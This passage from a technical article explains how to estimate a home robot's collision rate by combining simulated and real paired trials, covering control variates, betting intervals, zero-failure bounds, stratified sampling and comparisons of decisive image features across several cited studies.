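The standard error of 1.1 points in the first case depends on a single approach that failed only in reality. One such approach in 100 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the usual range of plus or minus two standard errors sets the upper limit too low.

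Paired tests can also miss the difference between simulation and reality entirely. If 1% of approaches fail only in reality, there is a 37% chance that 100 pairs contain none of them. The makers would then see perfect agreement, make no correction and report 4%, with an interval from about 3.1% to 4.9% that excludes the true rate of 5%.

Some methods avoid the normal approximation by treating the estimate as a bet. For each possible value of the real average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, trial by trial, that the results will differ from that value. If the value is correct, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. The values against which the gambler does not reach 20 dollars form a 95% interval. This works for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits such as 0 and 1.

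Testers also tend to stop when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator results with betting intervals that stay valid no matter when testing stops, and demonstrates the method on synthetic examples. It builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which offers betting as an alternative to correcting a simulator's bias and includes an example with a real robot arm.

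### How many real trials this has saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested the full correction, with betting intervals, on a robot arm that moves objects around a table. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They paired each real trial with a simulated one, and could draw on over 2,100 objects from a public library for further simulated trials. The arm got partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

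| Control program and starting positions | Correlation in the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General program (π0), four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General program (π0), without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

For the first program, 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 60 pairs were as informative as about 80 real trials, a saving of 25%. At this correlation, the variance formula above would predict a saving of nearly half with the best weight. The full correction and the stricter intervals probably reduced the saving.

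The last row of the table shows how pooling different conditions can mislead. The fourth starting position was hard in both simulation and reality, so including it produced a correlation. Without it, the simulator could not predict which of the easier trials would go badly. Pooling results from wooden and glass tables could inflate the home robot's correlation in the same way.

To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated programs the same random seed and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run. For the general program, adding more simulation stopped narrowing the interval by about 500 extra trials, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

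The guarantee holds only if the simulated-only objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects with no counterpart in the real set, but the remaining ones could still be easier or harder to grasp than toy kitchen items. Such a difference would bias the estimate, and the pairs would not reveal it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to scenes reconstructed as splats. That could suit the home robot, though even good reconstructions of five living rooms provide little information about other living rooms.

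Simulation has reduced the number of real tests needed most for road vehicles. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real recordings with simulated counterparts and 781 further simulated scenes. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real recordings. The simulator reconstructed each scene from the recording of the real drive, so a close match was much easier to get than for a robot that chooses its own path through a replica.

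Luo and colleagues gained almost nothing from a simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07, and using 200 pairs with 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was only about 6% lower than with 200 real trials alone. They say that matching this improvement would take 38% more real tests. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, a 6% reduction needs only about 6% more, so they appear to have left the training pairs out of their figure.

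Luo and colleagues point out that *x* can come from recorded results of an earlier version of the software as well as from a simulator. The home robot's makers could test an old version and a new one on the same real approaches, and use the old version's much longer record to improve the estimate for the new one.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose all the real approaches succeed. If the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent approaches without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to

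*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which covers the evaluation of robots, illustrates the rule with a pilot of 300 independent runs and no incidents. That pilot supports an upper bound of about 1% and no lower. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without an incident. For the same reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues say that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that automated cars have a fatality rate comparable to human drivers'.

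The 1% bound assumes independent trials, and 300 approaches to ten tables are not independent. If results at the same table have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 approaches carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 7%. If every approach to the same table ends the same way, the makers have only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

Simulation cannot get around this limit without further assumptions. Every real collision either also happens in the simulated counterpart or happens only in reality, so

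real rate ≤ simulated rate + rate of collisions only in reality.

If *n* pairs of simulated and real approaches include no real collision that the simulator missed, the rate of such collisions could still be as high as 3/*n*. Running a million more approaches in simulation alone would not lower that limit. With 100 pairs, the makers can't rule out a rate of 3%, even if the simulated and real results agreed every time.

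### Real trials in the wrong rooms

The correction also fails if the real trials leave out the conditions that cause the collisions. Suppose one in ten approaches is to a glass table and the rest are to wooden ones. The simulated collision rate is 1% for both materials. For wood, the real rate is also 1%, and the same approaches fail as in simulation. For glass, the real rate is 30%, which brings the overall real rate to 3.9%.

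If the makers happen to run all 100 pairs with wooden tables, the simulated and real outcomes agree every time, and the corrected estimate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. That error measures only the chance variation among approaches like the ones in the sample, so its small size makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Choosing the pairs at random from all approaches gives the right answer on average, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, because only about ten pairs involve glass. The makers can do better by estimating the two rates separately and combining them:

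*r̂* = 0.9 *r̂*_wood + 0.1 *r̂*_glass.

With 50 pairs for each material and the same total number of simulations, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. This estimate requires knowing how common glass tables are in customers' homes. The method also gives a separate collision rate for glass, which is more useful to a customer with a glass table than an average over everyone's furniture. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about averages and say their method does not yet handle rare, severe outcomes.

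Looking for failures is a different task from estimating how often they occur. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to choose real-system tests that are likely to fail. The home robot's makers could use such a method to find dangerous tables quickly. But a simple average of the chosen approaches would overstate the failure rate, so they would first have to weight each result by how likely such an approach is in a home.

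None of these methods can account for a condition absent from both the simulator and the real trials. If no test home had a baby gate, the estimated collision rate applies only to homes without baby gates.

### Failing at the same stage

A simulator can roughly match the real failure rate but get the causes wrong, as in the home searches by Gervet and colleagues. Suppose the robot hits the table in 10% of approaches in both the replica and the real room, but every collision in the replica happens because the wheels slip, and every collision in the real room happens because the camera misses the glass.

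*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares the stages at which trials stop. If *p*ₖ is the share of simulated trials that stop at stage *k* and *q*ₖ the share of real ones, the total variation distance between them is

½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|.

The distance between the distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. In the invented example it is only 0.1, because the 90% of approaches that succeed count as agreement. For rare failures, calculating the distance among failed trials alone would be more informative. In the example, that distance would be 1.

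The same work treats a simulated average as consistent with the real one if a 95% interval for their difference, based on 20 simulated and 20 real trials, includes zero. With pass/fail results, rates of 50% and 75% would usually count as consistent, because the interval extends almost 30 percentage points to either side of the measured difference. The test is therefore easy to pass, and running fewer trials would make it easier by widening the interval.

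### Making the same mistakes in both kinds of image

No indoor study appears to have compared the reasons for a vision model's decisions in matching real and rendered images, so the evidence here is from road scenes. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) first compared a model's mistakes. They took street photographs in which people had labelled every pixel, used an image generator to create a new picture from each set of labels, and ran the same labelling network on both versions.

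Scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians. But two images can have equal scores with errors in different places, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the network's output whether the input was real or synthetic. The classifier could tell them apart, so the network behaved systematically differently on the two kinds of image.

### Comparing the evidence behind a decision

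*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares real and synthetic images by the parts that a system's decision depends on. For each image, a program searches for the smallest change that would alter the system's output, and the pixels it has to change are the decisive features. Because the result varies, the program repeats the search several times and averages the results into a coarse 16 by 16 map. Decisive-feature fidelity is the mean squared difference between the maps for a real image and its synthetic twin, so a lower value is better.

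Such a map might show that the home robot stops because of the edge of the glass tabletop in the rendered room, but because of a vase on the table in the real one. Neither test ends in a collision, but the real robot would not stop at the table if somebody moved the vase.

Safaei and colleagues tested three systems on 2,126 pairs of street photographs and computer-made copies of the same views. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), they ran a stricter test with ten retrained image generators on 96 pairs and repeated it on 60 pairs from two scenes the generators had not trained on. The table shows the rank correlation between how well a system's outputs agreed and how far apart the decisive maps were. The correlation would be −1 if agreement in output always meant agreement in evidence.

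| System | First study, held-out pairs | Later study, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Area the car can drive on | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.13 | −0.02 |

So agreement in output barely predicted agreement in evidence. Safaei and colleagues take this to mean that systems often reach similar answers in different ways. But the correlations would also be close to zero if the maps were mostly noise. To address this, their later work included a control with a planted difference in mechanism, which showed up in the maps but not in output agreement. The control shows that the method can work, but not how much of an ordinary distance is noise. They also compared two ways of making the maps, which gave a reliable ranking of the generators only for the drivable area.

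They also found that a generator whose pictures had visibly failed got the best average score on one version of the measure for lane lines, so a tester should not treat a low distance as proof of a good simulation.

The pass marks are another weakness. In the first study, Safaei and colleagues set them so that 90% or 95% of an initial set of real and synthetic pairs would pass. A new pair that passes therefore differs no more than most of the initial pairs did, and those may have differed a lot. A better standard would be the difference between two real photographs of the same scene taken moments apart. If a rendered image differs from a photograph no more than a second photograph does, the difference is small enough to ignore for that system.

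The first study also used the measure to improve an image generator, and the decisive maps for real and generated pictures became more similar on held-out pairs. The later study did not reproduce this result. None of the three systems showed a significant improvement over a generator trained without the measure, though 96 pairs are too few to exclude a small one. Safaei and colleagues changed both the training method and the test between the studies, so they can't tell which change removed the benefit.

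A third paper, *C-DFF* (2026), makes the maps easier to use by adding up the decisive evidence for each kind of object. Walls and sky influenced steering more in synthetic images than in real ones, while traffic signs and trucks influenced it less. Engineers can use these differences to decide where to look first. If the sky affects steering in simulation, the simulated sky may be at fault, or the network may have a flaw that rarely matters on real roads. An indoor version could show whether a robot's decision to stop depends on the tabletop, the table legs or the carpet.

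All three papers use colour images from the same few street sequences. The first does not test several sensors together or a moving vehicle that reacts to what it detects, and leaves both for future work. For a depth camera, the method would have to change the depth readings realistically, for instance by removing the whole tabletop at once. The home robot's makers could try a cruder version without special software. They could cover the tabletop, then the legs, then remove the vase, and see which change makes the robot fail to stop in each kind of room.

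### Matching the evidence to the claim

Developers of automated cars have worked on these problems for longer than makers of household robots, but they rarely check several kinds of agreement at once. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, of which 76% tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes). They warn that reducing one difference, or adding real equipment to a test, does not establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same conclusion.

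If the home robot's makers claim a collision rate, an inspector should ask for the collision results from paired trials, because a comparison of depth images can't support that claim. The inspector also needs to know how the makers chose the real rooms, how many different tables they used, which software version they tested, and how many pairs fell into each of the four outcomes. With this information, anyone can recalculate the estimate and see how much it depends on a single approach.
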